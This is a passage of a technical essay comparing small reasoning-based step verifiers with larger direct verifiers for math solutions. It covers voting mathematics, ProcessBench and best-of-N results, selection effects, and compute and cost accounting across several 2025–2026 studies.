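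Voting is the natural remedy for slips that differ from one chain to the next. Let p be the probability that a single chain reaches the right verdict on a particular step, and sample nine chains independently. The probability that at least five of them are right is

C(9,5) p⁵(1 − p)⁴ + C(9,6) p⁶(1 − p)³ + … + p⁹,

where C(9,5) is the number of ways to choose five chains out of nine. For p = 0.6 this comes to 73%. For p = 0.4 it comes to 27%, worse than a single chain. Voting amplifies whichever verdict the model reaches more often, right or wrong.

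A realistic test contains both kinds of step. Take a set of 100 in which 70 are easier steps with p = 0.6 and 30 are harder steps with p = 0.4. The table gives the expected percentage of right verdicts. (The last column changes one assumption, explained below.)

| Chains | Easier steps | Harder steps | All steps | All steps, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 | 56 | 58 |
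| 9 | 73 | 27 | 59 | 61 |
| 25 | 85 | 15 | 64 | 60 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 | 69 | 57 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 70 | 56 |

Overall accuracy rises from 54% with one chain to 59% with nine, but it can never pass 70% because the vote settles on the wrong verdict for every harder step. Going from 25 chains to 101 quadruples the computation but adds only five percentage points.

Average accuracy can also improve while the recovery rate falls. Suppose 20 of the 100 steps are gap steps, which only the larger direct verifier judges correctly. Gap steps are likely to be harder than average, so say 14 are harder steps and 6 are easier ones. A single chain recovers 46% of the gap steps on average, and nine chains recover 41%. As the number of chains grows, the recovery rate falls towards 30%, while accuracy on all 100 steps rises from 54% with a single chain towards 70%.

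Chains may also share errors. In the simple model above, every easier step has p = 0.6. The same 60% average could instead come from 56 steps on which each chain is right with probability 0.75 and 14 on which every chain makes the same mistake (56 × 0.75 = 42, or 60% of 70). A single chain is then as accurate as before, but the ceiling drops from 70% to 56%. As the last column of the table shows, accuracy at first rises faster than without shared errors, because the vote quickly gets the 56 steps right. Additional chains then reduce total accuracy, because they add little on those steps while the vote keeps getting worse on the harder ones. A single chain's accuracy does not reveal shared errors, so a developer has to measure how verdicts on the same step vary.

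The chains are likely to share errors because, although they are sampled independently, they all come from the same model and respond to the same problem and solution. If the solution's wording leads the model to overlook the word "each", it may do so in most of the chains. In the algebra example in the previous section, nearly half of the chains seem to have accepted the faulty line. If the model accepted it more than half the time, adding more votes would make the wrong verdict more likely.

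With enough votes, the outcome for a step depends on whether p is above or below one half. Adding votes doesn't change p, but a larger model, a better way of reasoning, or outside evidence such as the output of GenPRM's programs can raise it.

### Missing facts and ideas

Some failures come from missing knowledge rather than from slips or the number of operations. A verifier may not have learned the conditions under which a theorem holds, or the formula for W(n). A larger model has the most direct advantage here because it can store more information from its training data. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that width, which helps little with sequential calculation, may matter more than depth for problems that depend on knowledge.

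A model can sometimes make up for not knowing a method by working through more steps. If it doesn't know the formula, it could list all 120 arrangements of the five letters and count those with no letter in its own envelope. That might take thousands of tokens, with many chances for error, and it soon becomes impractical, because ten letters have 3,628,800 arrangements. Reasoning can also help the model recall a fact that it would not use in an immediate answer, but it cannot supply a convention or definition that the model never learned.

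Sampling several chains helps if the model occasionally has the right idea, but a majority vote tends to lose this benefit. Suppose one chain in 20 finds the flaw in a step and the rest accept it. Among nine chains, there is a 37% chance that at least one finds the flaw, but only about a 0.003% chance that five or more do. A lone correct chain is useful only if something distinguishes it from the others, such as a counterexample whose numbers anyone can substitute to see that the step fails. A vague remark that the step looks doubtful isn't enough, because a system that rejected a step whenever one chain in nine objected would also reject many correct steps.

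### Is checking easier than solving?

A small verifier might manage with less knowledge and skill than a larger one if checking an answer takes less of both than finding it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorization as an example. A person looking for the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by one prime after another would not find one until the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, because the factors are all the evidence the check needs. Similarly, in convex optimization, a solver can supply a certificate that lets others confirm that no better solution exists.

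The claim about the letters comes with no such evidence. A verifier has nothing to multiply out, so the obvious way to check the number 45 is to do the count.

He et al. argue that if a shallow, one-pass verifier could check a bare final answer, it could also find the answer. This holds when there are few possible answers. The letters can have only 121 possible totals, from 0 to 120, so a verifier that could judge any one of them in a single pass could test them all in parallel and pick out the right one. The argument does not apply to factorization, because the number of candidate factors grows exponentially with the number of digits. A shallow circuit can check factors by multiplying them, since multiplication is in TC⁰, but nobody knows of a shallow circuit that finds them. Checking can be much easier than solving when there are too many possible answers to try but each can be tested quickly.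 Many steps in a written solution state one intermediate value without its working, and checking those may be only slightly easier than solving them.

This leads to a serious argument against small verifiers. If a verifier checks a step by working out the result for itself, it can be no better at checking than it is at solving. To see how the limit works, suppose that a verifier accepts a step only if its own result agrees. Let s be the probability that its result is right. If the step and the verifier's result are both wrong, let m be the probability that they are wrong in the same way. Then

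true positive rate = s

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − s) × m

With s = 0.6 and m = 0.1, the verifier accepts only 60% of correct steps but rejects 96% of wrong ones. The 96% overstates the verifier's ability, because 36 of those percentage points come from cases where its own result was also wrong but happened to differ from the solution's. If the generator and verifier tend to make the same mistakes, so that m is 0.5, the verifier rejects only 80% of wrong steps. A verifier that is weak at solving problems therefore errs mainly by rejecting correct work, and Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of such rejections on hard problems.

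A step verifier only has to get from one line of a proof to the next, and a small model may be able to do this for every step of a proof it could never have found. It can also reason as it works, so the relevant success rate s is the one it achieves with a chain of thought, which is much higher than its rate when it answers immediately.

The verifier also has a definite claim to test, and it can often do so without deriving the right result. In the algebra example, putting x = 8 into both sides of the faulty line gives −1 and 0.5, which is enough to reject it. In the letters example, the first letter can go into any of four wrong envelopes, and by symmetry each choice leaves the same number of ways to place the others. The total must therefore be a multiple of 4, which rules out 45.

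Tests like these are better at exposing wrong steps than at confirming right ones. The totals 40 and 48 are also multiples of 4, so a verifier deciding whether to accept 44 still needs to count. The test also takes little computation only if the model thinks of the symmetry, and a small model may not think of it.

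## Have small reasoning verifiers matched larger ones?

Small reasoning verifiers have matched the average scores of much larger verifiers that answer without reasoning first. They usually score lower than larger verifiers that also reason, and the smallest models score much lower. The best-known comparisons use larger verifiers that don't reason first, so a match reported there may not hold against ones that do.

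### GenPRM and a direct verifier ten times its size

Zhao and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper that the 7-billion-parameter (7B) GenPRM surpasses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a direct step verifier, and that the 1.5B version outperforms GPT-4o. Both claims concern average F1 on *ProcessBench*, and both depend on GenPRM using eight votes.

| Verifier | How it judges | One pass or chain | Eight votes |
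|---|---|---|---|
| Direct 7B, GenPRM's training data | direct | 60.0 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | direct | 73.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | direct | 78.3 | |
| GenPRM-1.5B | reasoning and code | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | reasoning and code | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | reasoning and code | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | prompted critic | 61.9 | |
| o1-mini | prompted critic that reasons at length | 87.9 | |

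GenPRM-7B scores 3.1 points below the 72B model with one reasoning chain and 2.2 points above it with eight. To get the higher score, GenPRM-7B writes an analysis and runs programs eight times per solution, while the 72B model reads each solution once and outputs its scores. The result shows that a small model with reasoning can match a large one without it, but not how well a 72B model would do if it reasoned too.

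The benefit of reasoning depends on which direct verifier is the baseline. Zhao and colleagues trained a direct 7B verifier on their own data, which had only 23,000 examples, and it scored 60.0. Adding reasoning and code raised the score by 15.2 points, even with a single chain. The Qwen team's direct 7B verifier was trained on about 344,000 examples and scored 73.5, only 1.7 points below GenPRM-7B's single chain. Direct verifiers seem to need many more labels, and a single chain seems to have little advantage over a direct verifier trained on that many. Starting from 73.5, increasing the size to 72B parameters adds 4.8 points, and switching to GenPRM with eight votes adds 7.0.

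Part of GenPRM's lead comes from running code. A 7B version trained only on written analyses scored 78.8 with eight votes, about level with the 72B model. The choice of training labels may also account for a little of the lead. Zhao and colleagues compared the *ProcessBench* scores of eight rules for labelling steps, and the published model uses the rule that scored best. The other seven scored between 78.5 and 80.2 with eight votes, so the 7B model would have matched the 72B model under any of them, though sometimes only barely.

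The size of the benchmark limits how small a difference it can reliably detect. If a verifier is right about 80% of flawed solutions and 80% of correct ones, its average F1 has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two such verifiers has a standard error of about 1.1 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to fail on the same solutions. GenPRM-7B's lead of 2.2 points is therefore probably real. The 1.5B model's lead of 1.5 points over GPT-4o could easily be luck, and the model is 28 points behind GPT-4o on the grade-school subset. GPT-4o also wasn't specially trained as a verifier, so that comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

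### When the larger verifier reasons too

The three sizes of GenPRM allow a fairer test, because they all reason and were trained on the same data. The 7B model scores 80.5 when it votes over eight reasoning chains, which beats the 32B model's 77.6 with one chain. The 32B model leads by 2.4 points when both use one chain and by 2.1 when both use eight. That 0.3-point difference is far too small to mean anything, so there is no sign that voting closes the gap.

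Voting with eight chains added a similar amount at each size, with gains of 6.1 points at 1.5B, 5.3 at 7B and 5.0 at 32B. With one chain, going from 1.5B to 7B added 17.9 points, but going from 7B to 32B added only 2.4. The 7B model with eight votes therefore scored higher than the 32B model with one chain, while the 1.5B model with eight votes was still 11.8 points below the 7B model with one chain.

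Voting over eight chains should remove many of the errors that vary between chains, so a gain of only 6 points suggests that on many solutions most of the 1.5B model's chains reach the same wrong verdict.

The narrow gap between 7B and 32B may not be due to size alone. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models from DeepSeek, which had built the 1.5B and 7B models on versions of Qwen specialised for mathematics and the 32B model on a general-purpose version. A 32B model with the same mathematical preparation might have had a larger lead. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini also reached 87.9 from a prompt alone, 5.3 points more than GenPRM-32B with eight votes, so higher scores than GenPRM's were possible.

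In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models of 2B, 7B and 9B parameters to verify solutions to grade-school math problems, and compared them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that they only prompted. All the verifiers wrote chains of thought and had the same number of votes. All three Gemma verifiers picked correct solutions more often than Gemini did. When the 9B verifier chose among Gemini's own solutions, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

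This result shows what training on Gemini's own reasoning chains can do for a small verifier, but not that reasoning can replace size, because both sides reasoned. A more informative test by Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the trained verifier. The verifiers had learned only from grade-school problems and were tested on competition problems. Reasoning verifiers beat direct classifiers at every size, but larger verifiers still did better at classifying solutions and at best-of-N, whether they reasoned first or answered directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of a chain because they are better at writing text. If that is right, a small model should gain less from reasoning than a large one does, but three sizes from two generations of Gemma are too few to establish this.

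Sometimes a larger reasoning verifier does worse. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same 1,000 chains, and the largest came last on both of the olympiad-level subsets:

| ThinkPRM size | OlympiadBench F1 | Unusable outputs | Omni-MATH F1 | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 76.3 | 1.4% | 75.7 | 2.4% |
| 7B | 73.4 | 1.1% | 74.0 | 1.4% |
| 14B | 87.3 | 2.3% | 85.7 | 2.3% |
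| 32B | 73.1 | 15.1% | 73.2 | 7.9% |

(These appear to be scores for accepting or rejecting whole solutions, so they cannot go beside GenPRM's.)

The table mainly shows that the choice of base model and training can outweigh a twofold or even twentyfold difference in size, not that small models are better. The 32B verifier often failed to produce a usable verdict, which could explain most of its deficit on OlympiadBench but less of it on Omni-MATH. It also started from a different model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which trailed the 14B model even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning updated all parameters only in the two smaller models.

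### A 27B judge with 32 votes

The largest difference in size comes from work outside step verification. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B model that rates answers to all kinds of requests, most of which have no answer key. Given a request and several answers, the model writes its criteria, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. To use more computation, the method repeats this many times with new criteria each time and adds up each answer's scores.

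On Reward Bench, where the task is to pick the better answer, DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 with one run and 88.5 with a vote over 32 runs. The higher score is comparable to that of a 671B model that Liu and colleagues trained for the same task. They also trained another model to predict which runs were sound. Counting only the votes from the half it rated highest raised DeepSeek-GRM's score to 90.4, above that of the 671B model.

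The larger models ran only once, so this comparison has the same weakness as GenPRM's headline result. The size ratio also exaggerates the difference between the models, because the 671B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. The two models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

Part of the apparent benefit of voting comes from offsetting the harm done by random sampling. Over four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 with one randomly sampled run and 71.0 with a vote over 32, a gain of 3.1 points. But a single run that always chose the most probable next token averaged 69.9, only 1.1 points below the vote. GenPRM's one-chain scores also come from random sampling, so its gain of 5 to 6 points may include some of the same effect.

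The most relevant benchmark for step verification is PPE Correctness, whose tasks have answers that can be checked. DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 on it with 32 votes, and 63.2 with the filter. A direct verifier that Liu and colleagues built from the same 27B base model scored 66.7. So reasoning with 32 votes did not match even a direct verifier of the same size at judging which answer was right. DeepSeek-GRM's better overall score came from the other benchmarks.

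### ThinkPRM as a guide for search

A verifier can also guide the generator before a solution is complete. Guided beam search keeps several unfinished solutions, called beams, and the generator proposes a few next steps for each. The verifier scores the proposals, the search keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Khalifa and colleagues used a 3B Llama model as the generator, with four proposals per beam and at most 20 rounds.

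ThinkPRM-1.5B guided beam search better than two larger direct verifiers, the 7B Math-Shepherd-PRM and the 8B RLHFlow-Deepseek-PRM. With 16 beams, the share of problems solved was over 7 percentage points higher with ThinkPRM than with RLHFlow-Deepseek-PRM, the stronger of the two. Averaging four chains per judgement added more than 5 further points. ThinkPRM was also about 5 points ahead of a direct verifier built from the same 1.5B model and trained on all of PRM800K.

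Those two larger verifiers were weak baselines, however. In Zhao and colleagues' table of *ProcessBench* scores, RLHFlow's 8B model gets 26.6 and Math-Shepherd's 7B model gets 31.5, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's direct 7B verifier. Beating the first two is little evidence that a 1.5B verifier can replace a good 7B one.

The test set was also small. To save computation, Khalifa and colleagues used 100 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the usual set of competition problems, so a lead of 7 points is a lead of 7 problems. Suppose the two searches had different outcomes on 15 problems, with ThinkPRM's search solving 11 and the other search solving 4. If the verifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 12% of the time. The same lead would be stronger evidence if the searches had differed on fewer problems, but the number on which they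 differed is not public.

The best-of-N tests used the 14B version of ThinkPRM. On the same 100 problems, it did as well as or better than a direct 14B verifier at every number of solutions. Averaging four chains improved the results further, but averaging eight was hardly better than four. On 86 physics questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, ThinkPRM led by 8 points (about 7 questions) at 32 solutions. On 200 programming problems, it led by 4.5 points (9 problems). These leads are modest, but they go in the same direction on subjects that neither verifier had trained on. Because the two verifiers are the same size, the results support the view that reasoning improves on direct verification, but they don't show that it can make up for having a smaller model.

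### Does equality survive selection?

A single misjudged solution barely changes a *ProcessBench* score, but in best-of-N it can determine which answer is selected. The risk of selecting a rare wrong solution with an extremely high score grows with N.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that the generator's solution to a problem is correct with probability c. With a small probability f, it is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. All other wrong solutions score below the correct ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N solutions include at least one correct solution and none of the misleading kind:

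P(success) = (1 − f)^N − (1 − f − c)^N

The table takes c = 0.1 and compares two verifiers, one of which has ten times as many misleading solutions as the other.

| Solutions sampled (N) | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 32 | 82% | 95% |
| 100 | 61% | 95% |
| 400 | 13% | 82% |

The two verifiers are equally useful for choosing among four solutions, but the first is nearly useless with 400. Their *ProcessBench* scores would still be almost the same, because they would differ on only about ten of its 2,221 flawed solutions. A small verifier can therefore match a larger one's F1 on the benchmark and still be much worse at choosing among many solutions.

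Real declines have been gentler than in this model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6B direct verifier trained only on final answers. It picked better answers as the number of solutions rose to 400 and worse ones beyond that. They attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier, which a wider search is more likely to find, and used 100 solutions in their other tests.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) has newer figures for reasoning verifiers. It applies one verification procedure, without extra training, to Qwen3 models of three sizes and reports the percentage of problems solved by best-of-N:

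| Problems | Solutions sampled (N) | 0.6B verifier | 1.7B verifier | 4B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500 | 64 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 76.2 |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 32 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 54.5 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 64 | 44.9 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 128 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 57.4 |

When the number of solutions increased from 64 to 128, the 0.6B verifier got worse on both sets of problems, the 1.7B verifier improved on one and declined on the other, and the 4B verifier improved on both. We would expect this if more solutions mislead smaller verifiers, but the declines are small. The one on MATH-500 is five problems out of 500. The differences between sizes are much larger. On MATH-500, the 0.6B verifier's best result is more than 10 points below the 4B verifier's worst.

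There is a little evidence that reasoning itself protects verifiers against selection pressure. On the 86 GPQA questions, the direct 14B verifier's results fell sharply at 32 solutions, while ThinkPRM's did not. But Khalifa and colleagues also reduced that pressure in most of their tests, including this one, by adding up the scores of all the solutions that gave the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total, so a single misleading solution could seldom win.

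Selection is stronger still when a verifier's judgements train the generator, because each round of training moves the generator towards whatever the verifier prefers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this in creative writing, using judges of five sizes from 0.6B to 14B, each in a reasoning and a direct version. A generator wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the generator more likely to write stories like the chosen one. A separate 32B judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, then compared the trained generators' stories.

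On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32B judge more often than the direct judges did at every size, and voting over 5 or 16 chains raised agreement slightly further. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the direct judge produced the better generator, measured by both its peak rating and the average of its five best ratings. When judge and generator both had 4B parameters, the generator's peak rating was 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated generator's stories would win about 71% of comparisons between the two. The generator trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 reached at the same point with an untrained reasoning judge.

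This result suggests that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test may not show how useful it is in training, but it does not establish that reasoning caused the problem. The direct judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so they differ in more than their written reasoning. The 32B judge that supplied the labels and compared the stories was also a direct judge from the same model family, so the smaller direct judges may share its quirks. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Quality in fiction is also much harder to define than the correctness of a step.

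The design is nonetheless close to what a study of step verifiers would need, because it varies judge size both with and without reasoning. Larger direct judges trained better generators, even when the judge was bigger than the generator. The effect of size was less consistent for reasoning judges. Among step verifiers, GenPRM comes closest to this design, with three sizes and two vote counts, but it has a direct counterpart trained on the same data at only one of those sizes.

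### *ProcessBench* in late 2026

Small verifiers have since passed GenPRM's headline scores without voting. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, as a step verifier. A version trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 83.0 on *ProcessBench* with one chain per solution, slightly more than GenPRM-32B with eight votes. Before this training, Qwen3-4B already scored 74.3, close to GenPRM-7B's score with a single chain.

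A second version was trained on labels that the researchers produced with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model wrote each proof in ordinary language and in Lean's language side by side, and the ordinary steps were labeled according to whether Lean accepted the formal ones. The table compares both versions with four commercial models, which had the same instructions but no special training. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are harder tests, and IMO-GradingBench is built from graded proofs of olympiad problems. Scores on these two tests are balanced accuracies, the average of accuracy on correct work and accuracy on flawed work.

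| Verifier | *ProcessBench* | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

On ProcessBench, a 4B verifier is within 2 points of the best of these models and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is 23 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Hard2Verify and 28 points behind on IMO-GradingBench, where it scores barely above the 50 expected from random guessing.

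*ProcessBench* has evidently lost most of its power to separate strong verifiers. All four commercial models score below the 87.9 that Zhao and colleagues listed for o1-mini, a model from 2024. The prompt and the benchmark's conventions about what counts as an error probably now affect the score as much as skill does, since these models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note, for example, that *ProcessBench* accepts a poorly justified step if the solution is still valid, whereas their Lean labels can be stricter. The 4B verifier trained on PRM800K may have learned conventions closer to those of *ProcessBench*, which would explain why it beats the version trained on Lean labels on that benchmark but loses to it on both harder tests.

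More training narrows the gap on the harder tests. A separate, longer run that ended with 300 updates on the Lean labels brought the 4B verifier to 79.0 on Hard2Verify, 2 points behind Claude Opus 5, and to 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, 10 points behind. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained 0.6B and 8B verifiers on the Lean labels, and both improved on both tests. But all of these verifiers reason, so the experiment cannot show how much larger a verifier would have to be to do as well without reasoning.

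Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had the two trained 4B verifiers choose among several proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems. As the number of proofs grew, the verifier trained with Lean labels chose correct ones more often. The other verifier, which had scored 83.0 on *ProcessBench*, stayed close to random choice.

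## Is a small verifier that reasons cheaper than a larger one?

On *ProcessBench*, a 7B verifier that uses eight reasoning chains per solution can outscore a 72B verifier that judges without reasoning. Whether it also takes less compute depends mainly on how many tokens it generates.

### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it reads or writes. The cost of a verdict is therefore roughly

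operations = 2 × parameters × tokens processed.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the tokens a model writes. Reading a token takes about as many operations. Suppose a problem and its solution fill 500 tokens and each reasoning chain has 2,000. A direct 72B verifier reads the 500 tokens and writes almost nothing, so it needs 2 × 72 billion × 500 = 72 trillion operations. A 7B verifier with one chain processes 2,500 tokens and needs 35 trillion. With eight chains, it can read the problem and solution once and write 16,000 tokens, which takes 231 trillion operations. The table lists these operation counts with the *ProcessBench* scores of GenPRM and the Qwen team's direct verifiers.

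| Verifier | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct 7B | 500 | 7 | 73.5 |
| Direct 72B | 500 | 72 | 78.3 |
| Reasoning 7B, one chain | 2,500 | 35 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning 7B, eight chains | 16,500 | 231 | 80.5 |
| Reasoning 32B, one chain | 2,500 | 160 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning 32B, eight chains | 16,500 | 1,056 | 82.6 |

The 7B verifier uses half as much computation as the direct 72B verifier when it generates one chain, but scores lower; with eight chains it scores higher but uses 3.2 times as much. The two would reach equal accuracy somewhere between one and eight chains. Two chains would take 63 trillion operations and three would take 91 trillion, so at these lengths the small verifier saves computation only if two chains are enough to match the 72B verifier's accuracy, which can't be determined from the scores for one and eight chains.

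The small verifier compares more favorably with a larger one when both reason. Eight 7B chains use 1.4 times as much compute as one 32B chain and score 2.9 points higher. Five would use slightly less compute than the 32B chain.

The assumed 2,000 tokens may be too few for GenPRM, which writes an analysis and a program for every step. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an average of 7.56 steps per *ProcessBench* solution, which would leave about 265 tokens for each step. If GenPRM wrote 500 tokens per step, one pass at 7B would take 60 trillion operations and eight passes would take 430 trillion, six times as many as the direct 72B verifier. Zhao and colleagues list GenPRM's extra computation as a limitation.

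### What the rule leaves out

A small verifier needs less memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model's weights take up 14 gigabytes and a 72B model's take up 144, so someone with a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor can run the 7B verifier but not the 72B one, at least without compressing it.

A 7B verifier that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning is likely to take much longer over a single solution than a direct 72B verifier, even though it does half the arithmetic. A model can read a whole solution in one pass, but it has to write its reasoning one token at a time, and for each token the processor fetches the model's weights from memory again. The 7B model fetches its 14 gigabytes 2,000 times, or 28,000 gigabytes in all, while the 72B model fetches its 144 gigabytes once.

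Batching narrows the gap, because chains that the processor generates at the same time can share each fetch of the model's weights. Eight votes may then take little longer than one, and a service that checks hundreds of solutions at once comes closer to the figures in the table. Memory again limits batching, since the processor has to store intermediate values for every token of every unfinished chain.

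The rule also ignores attention, whose cost rises faster than the length of the text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give a fuller formula. When a model reads a tokens and then writes b, attention during the writing adds a cost in each layer proportional to

a × b + b(b − 1)/2.

After a 500-token solution, attention processes about 3 million token pairs for a 2,000-token chain and 10 million for a 4,000-token chain. Doubling the chain's length therefore more than triples the attention compute, while writing a second 2,000-token chain only doubles it. Attention is a small part of the total compute for chains this short, but it matters for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

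Caching stores the results of reading a text so that the model can reuse them. The figure of 231 trillion is based on all eight chains sharing one reading of the solution. If the model reread it for each chain, the figure would be 280 trillion. Caching saves much more when a verifier keeps returning to long documents. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this in dollars. Its system gives a model ten attempts at an office task, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and has it check them against the source files and choose the best. Checking and choosing cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, excluding the cost of generating the attempts. Between 86% and 91% of the input tokens came from the cache, at a reduced price. At full price, the costs would have been $5.40 and $13.06.

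The cache discount therefore cut the cost of checking by a factor of more than three, while switching from Opus to Flash cut it by a factor of 2.7. The checking method mattered even more. With Flash, a rival method that compares attempts in pairs cost ten times as much as VeriHarness and produced roughly half the improvement. Each model checked only its own attempts, so the experiment can't show whether Flash could replace Opus as a verifier.

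### Checking solutions or generating more of them

If the aim is to get a correct final answer, the computation used for verification could instead be used to generate more solutions. The simplest way to use these solutions is self-consistency, which chooses the most common final answer among them. Earlier studies usually compared self-consistency with a reasoning verifier at the same number of solutions, without counting the computation used for verification. On that basis, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B verifier that writes 32 verification chains per solution looks efficient, because it matches self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions.

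Singhi and colleagues gave both methods the same total budget. They used the same model to solve and to verify, so parameters cancel out and the cost of S solutions with V verifications each is proportional to

C = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. They set λ to 2 for fine-tuned verifiers, whose chains are long, and to 1 for prompted ones. Four solutions with 32 verifications each then cost 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units, so the same budget would pay for 260 unverified solutions.

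At low budgets, self-consistency outperformed verification in every setting tested. The table shows how much more computation verification needed to match it, and how much verification gained at a higher budget. All multiples are relative to self-consistency.

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute to match | Gain at a higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
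| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | almost doubled at 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | prompted | | 2.5% at 256× |

Verification eventually outperforms self-consistency because self-consistency stops improving. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. If the most common answer is wrong by then, more solutions won't help, but a verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appears only rarely.

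The gains are less certain than the advantage of self-consistency at low budgets, which appeared with all four models and on all three kinds of test. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems, and 2.5% of the 64 GPQA problems is fewer than two. AIME, a hard high-school competition, has only 30 problems a year.

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a budget C between solutions and verifications. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of verifications for the other two models they fitted.

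In most cases a verifier needed at least 32 chains per solution to do well, which the researchers take as a sign that single chains are unreliable. By the cost rule, 32 chains of 2,000 tokens from a 7B verifier take 903 trillion operations, more than 12 times as many as the direct 72B verifier needs.

Better training can greatly reduce the computation that a small verifier needs. One study compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one only prompted and the other fine-tuned on verification chains written by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned version matched the prompted version's performance with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation, even though its chains were twice as long. The number of votes used in one study may therefore be a poor guide to the number that a better-trained model would need.

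A direct verifier can also be combined with self-consistency. Montgomery and colleagues trained a direct verifier with 1.5B parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a 32B reasoning verifier. A separate 32B model wrote the solutions to problems from AIME 2025. With 32 solutions per problem, self-consistency reached 66.6% accuracy, best-of-N with the direct verifier reached 60.8%, and a hybrid of the two reached 69.1%. The hybrid averages the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions gave that answer.

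Generating the 32 solutions took 20,000 trillion operations. The direct verifier added 410 trillion, or 2%, while Heimdall added 31,000 trillion with one reasoning chain per solution. Heimdall was ahead only at budgets above about 22,000 trillion operations, slightly more than it took to generate the 32 solutions. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the direct hybrid stayed ahead up to 22.5 minutes per problem. Its lead was 15.3% at 13.8 minutes but only 2.8% at 15.7 minutes, so the larger figure is a poor guide to its lead at other budgets.

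This experiment paired a small direct verifier with a large reasoning one, so it cannot show that a small reasoning verifier would lose to a large direct one. It does show that reasoning chains can be long, since by the simple rule Heimdall processed roughly 15,000 tokens per solution. A 7B verifier that wrote a chain of that length about a 500-token solution would use three times as much compute as a 72B verifier that judged the solution directly.

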